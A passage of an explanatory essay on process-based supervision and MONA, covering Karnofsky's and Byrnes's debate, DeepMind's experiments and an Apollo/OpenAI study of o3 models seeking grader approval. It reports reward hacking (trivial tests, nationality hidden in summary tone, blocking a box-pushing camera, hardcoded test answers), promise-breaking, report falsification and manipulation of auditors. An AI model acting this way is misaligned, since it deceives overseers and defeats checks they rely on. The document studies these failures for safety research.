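Machine learning's history since then supports the claim about missing results only indirectly. DeepSeek's success with rewards for final answers came mostly in mathematics and programming, so it is weak evidence about 30-year forecasts. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results had replaced more structured ones. They worry that developers will find it hard to return to structured systems, because training a whole system on one measure nearly always improves that measure while making the system's parts harder to understand.

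The weakest premise is that people can judge the individual steps. A judge might approve every step of a 30-year plan without any record of how such plans turn out. The argument about gaming also depends on the judge, because approval is itself a measure of quality, and poor work can receive it.

### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up the idea in 2022 but relied on a different safeguard. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, reconstructed Karnofsky's version after a long exchange with him. Its central rule is that no training signal may pass through real-world consequences. In outline, it works like this:

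1. The agent thinks in a closed environment. It may read a stored copy of the internet, but it cannot send data out or talk to anyone.
2. It proposes one action in the outside world, such as sending a particular email.
3. Auditors stop a small share of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and rate how good each one looks.
4. Training uses the rating to adjust only what the agent did since its previous proposal.
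5. Proposals that nobody audits go ahead, and the agent starts work on the next one.

Karnofsky's rule requires only that the agent can't affect the outside world during the period that training adjusts, so the agent may think for five hours in a way that nobody can follow. Stuhlmüller and Byun, by contrast, want people to understand the parts of the system.

Suppose an agent gains a little money or influence it should not have, nobody notices, and this helps it with its task. Training on results would reinforce the behaviour, and over many rounds the agent could become bolder and better at hiding it. Under Karnofsky's rule, training never uses an action's results, so it cannot reinforce an action for having worked.

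### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes accepts that the rule largely removes this danger. His objections are about what remains.

One problem is that auditors see the agent's sensible proposals but not the thinking that produced them, which is why Byrnes initially thought that calling the method process-based was "almost a shell game". Rewarding good proposals also rewards whatever thinking produces them, including planning ahead, inventing strategies and predicting what auditors will like. An agent with those skills would be better able to plan against its overseers if it ever had a reason to. Karnofsky's rule stops training from rewarding the use of those skills in the outside world, but it does not prevent the agent from acquiring them.

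Training also teaches the agent to persuade its auditors. At first, an agent might explain its proposals clearly because clear explanations get better ratings. Over time, the explanations could become manipulative, or include false claims that the auditors cannot check. Karnofsky replies that making proposals look better than they are is not the kind of habit that leads an AI to escape human control. Byrnes agrees, but it is still a serious failure for someone who simply wants good decisions.

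Byrnes worries more that an agent may learn goals that generalise badly. Auditors care about consequences, so an agent that predicts consequences will be better at predicting ratings. It may then start to care about the consequences themselves. If it gave up approval now for a later gain, training would correct it. But in familiar situations, seeking approval and seeking those consequences may never conflict, so training would have nothing to correct. They could conflict for the first time in a new situation where the agent can do great harm. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely than the danger his rule addresses. Their disagreement concerns AI systems more capable than any they could test, and Byrnes warns that his view assumes a design quite unlike today's language models.

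### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the same idea into an algorithm, MONA, and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent is trained to maximize only its immediate reward, which includes approval from a judge who considers the action's likely long-term effects.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in situation s that maximises

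r(s, a) + E[all later rewards]

MONA instead maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the judge's approval. Approval estimates how much the action improves the agent's later prospects, and the judge must give it without seeing what the action leads to.

If the judge's estimate were perfect, the sum would equal Q(s, a), the quality of the decision, and luck in later events would not affect it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent would then learn the best policy. If approval instead equals the later reward that an expert could expect, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Jia and colleagues show that a learner can go wrong by adding up Q-values over an episode, but MONA never does this.

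The paper compares incentives using a definition from earlier work on causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if that thing lies on a causal path from the agent's action to the reward that training maximises. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has one to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the judge's approval. The MONA agent can still gain by fooling the judge about the present action, but not by setting up a trick that increases later rewards.

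Farquhar and colleagues use the term "multi-step reward hacking" for setups in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the reward. They tested in three environments whether MONA prevents it.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward rose, but it did badly on better tests kept out of training. MONA led to better code, though the reward was lower. The size of the gain means little, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer after finding it otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

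In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone. In two applications that differed only in nationality, it called a Welsh woman's employment stable but suggested that an English woman's work history needed checking. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score collapsed. The MONA agent's score was close to 70% and did not depend on nationality.

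Both agents received the same rewards at each step in these two environments. The only difference was whether training also credited the first step with the second reward, so scoring each step was not enough to prevent the cheating. Training on a model's stated reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative about how the model decides.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first. If the honest route of pushing in one box takes 6 moves and the trick takes 15, they earn 0.94 and 1.85 points respectively. Agents trained to look many moves ahead learned the trick, but the MONA agent, with approval based on an honest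 policy, did not.

### What the judge may learn from results

MONA's protection fails if approval depends on the outcome of the agent's action. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model decide from it and checking whether the decision was right. The trained agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality in its decisions.

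Process reward models trained on rollout labels give an agent the same incentives as outcome feedback, because any trick that works in the continuations earns a good label.

A judge can still use results from cases that the agent did not influence, such as a register of past operations, because the surgeon's future actions can't change those records. Retraining the judge on the agent's own results is riskier, because if a trick makes those results look good, the judge may learn to approve of it.

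Delegating the prediction to someone cleverer has a similar drawback. Farquhar and colleagues consider a judge who uses a prediction market to decide which loan summaries to approve. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without explaining why, so the judge would reward a trick he did not understand.

In a discussion of a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one of the researchers suggested letting the judge see the immediate effect of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent many simple mistakes in approval. But when chance affects the immediate effect, showing it to the judge brings luck back into the reward. In the one-call version of the two-tool example, the immediate effect is whether the tool worked, so a judge who saw it would know the whole result.

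### The cost in performance

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't maximise the total. It also rules out good actions that the judge does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant. A human judge would probably have marked it down. Go has an exact measure of winning, so there was no reason to distrust the result. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA when the measure of results is imperfect and nobody can reliably spot bad behaviour. They did not think the systems of early 2025 needed it.

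Byrnes expects the disadvantage of process-based feedback to become enormous for more capable systems. He imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. This might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project couldn't distinguish it from many similar questions that lead nowhere. To judge it properly, she might have to redo much of the work herself.

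He thinks the problem is worst when an agent needs information. Suppose it asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can judge only whether she would be unsure in its place, so training would favour requests that seem informative to auditors over requests that resolve the agent's own uncertainty. Auditors like Baron and Hershey's participants, who approved of an X-ray that could not change the treatment, would make this worse.

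The MONA researchers have several replies:

- The agent can explain its proposal before the judge scores it, though this gives it more room to persuade.
- Two AI systems can argue over which of two steps is better until a human judge is convinced.
- A judge who approves a wrong click can approve going back on the next step, so a mistake may make the agent slower without making it useless.
- In both language-model experiments, true performance improved under MONA, so the agent was not just learning to impress the judge.

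These experiments had only two steps per episode, so the judge could read everything that had happened. They do not test Byrnes's objection, which is about long projects where the agent knows far more than the judge. The proof that MONA can match an expert does not address this objection either, because the proof assumes that approval accurately reflects what the expert could achieve.

A small follow-up shows how much depends on the quality of approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the published data for a neural-network version of the box-pushing task:

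| Training | Used the camera trick | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

For the last row, Heath replaced the exact approval with two models, one trained to predict honest behaviour and the other to predict the trick. The agent never used the trick, but it rarely completed the task. It had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, which may explain most of the failure. The short training also makes the absence of cheating less impressive, because an agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole has had little chance to learn a longer trick.

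MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, some agents wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. This didn't earn more reward in the end, but only because the researchers penalized long code.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A MONA agent can still gain by influencing approval, so it matters whether models learn to aim at the judge's opinion. When a grader rewards good work, a model that does good work behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader.

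Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on either preference.

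In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between breaking the promise and failing the task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
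| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, and in tests of harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, company leaders or even an invented EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

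Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

All the evidence about how this tendency grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users.

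The researchers suspect that rewards for results are the main cause, so the study does not show that rewarding effort would make models more eager to please, but it does suggest what could go wrong if the grader judges effort. A model that tries to please the grader would supply whatever it believes the grader counts as effort, such as extra searches, cautious wording or a long list of alternatives. This would look like care when the grader recognises good decisions, but the model would also follow the grader's mistakes, even if it knew that its developers wanted something else.

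Hiding the criteria from a model would probably help less than it did with Chang and colleagues' forecasters, because a model can make thousands of scored attempts and learn from the scores what the grader rewards.

Rewarding an agent for results is safer in one respect, because a persuasive explanation can't change whether a petition reached 10,000 signatures. But the agent may try to change the event itself, whereas one rewarded for effort may try to sway the judge. Which danger is greater depends on whether the agent can more easily influence the event or the judge. A weather forecaster can't change the weather but might persuade a judge, while a trading system with billions to invest can move prices.

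### Indifference to results

Removing the incentive to control results also removes an ordinary reason for being thorough. Byrnes illustrates this with an office worker who believes, whenever he writes an email, that the world will end just before he presses Send and that his boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right. Even lazy and selfish employees have a reason to be thorough that he lacks, because they expect to deal with the replies.

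An agent trained on approval also differs from the Stoic archer because it has to appear to its judge to be focused on the target, whereas the archer has to actually be focused on it. These requirements are equivalent only if the judge notices everything a good archer would.

The two-tool example shows how this could lower the success rate. Suppose the judge scores only the first choice of tool. The agent picks the better tool, gets full marks and has no reason to check whether the call worked, so it succeeds 85% of the time. An agent rewarded for the result learns to notice a failure and switch tools, and it succeeds 94% of the time even if it starts with the worse tool.

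The obvious way to keep an agent from giving up after an error is to score every decision, including those it makes after the error, so that a sensible retry earns approval like any other good action. MONA scores decisions this way, so training an agent to maximize only its immediate reward does not by itself make it give up.

Precautions are harder to encourage because they help only if something goes wrong. For example, an agent about to make a payment should first save a reference number, so that it can check whether the payment went through if the tool returns an error. An agent trained on results could discover this precaution after enough double payments, but one trained on approval will learn it only if the judge already knows its value, perhaps from records of other agents' failures.

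The agent may also fail to follow through on its plans, because writing a backup plan and carrying it out are separate steps, each with its own approval. A reader of the MONA blog post compared the agent's steps to generations in an economic model, where each generation looks after its own interests and may undo the previous one's work. A member of the MONA team replied that the judge should keep the steps directed at the same goal, but accepted that this could fail if the judge is bad enough.

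Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which training counts actual rewards over the next few steps and relies on approval for everything after that. An agent would then gain from getting past a fault within those steps, but not from a scheme that takes longer to pay off. In the box-pushing task, looking further ahead helped the agent complete the task when approval was inaccurate, but when it looked too far ahead, it learned the camera trick again. Counting actual rewards, even over a few steps, would also make the training signal depend partly on chance again.

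Designers would have to choose a window long enough for the agent to recover from ordinary faults but too short for it to benefit from cheating. The box-pushing task had such a window, but there would be none in a task where recovery takes longer than cheating.
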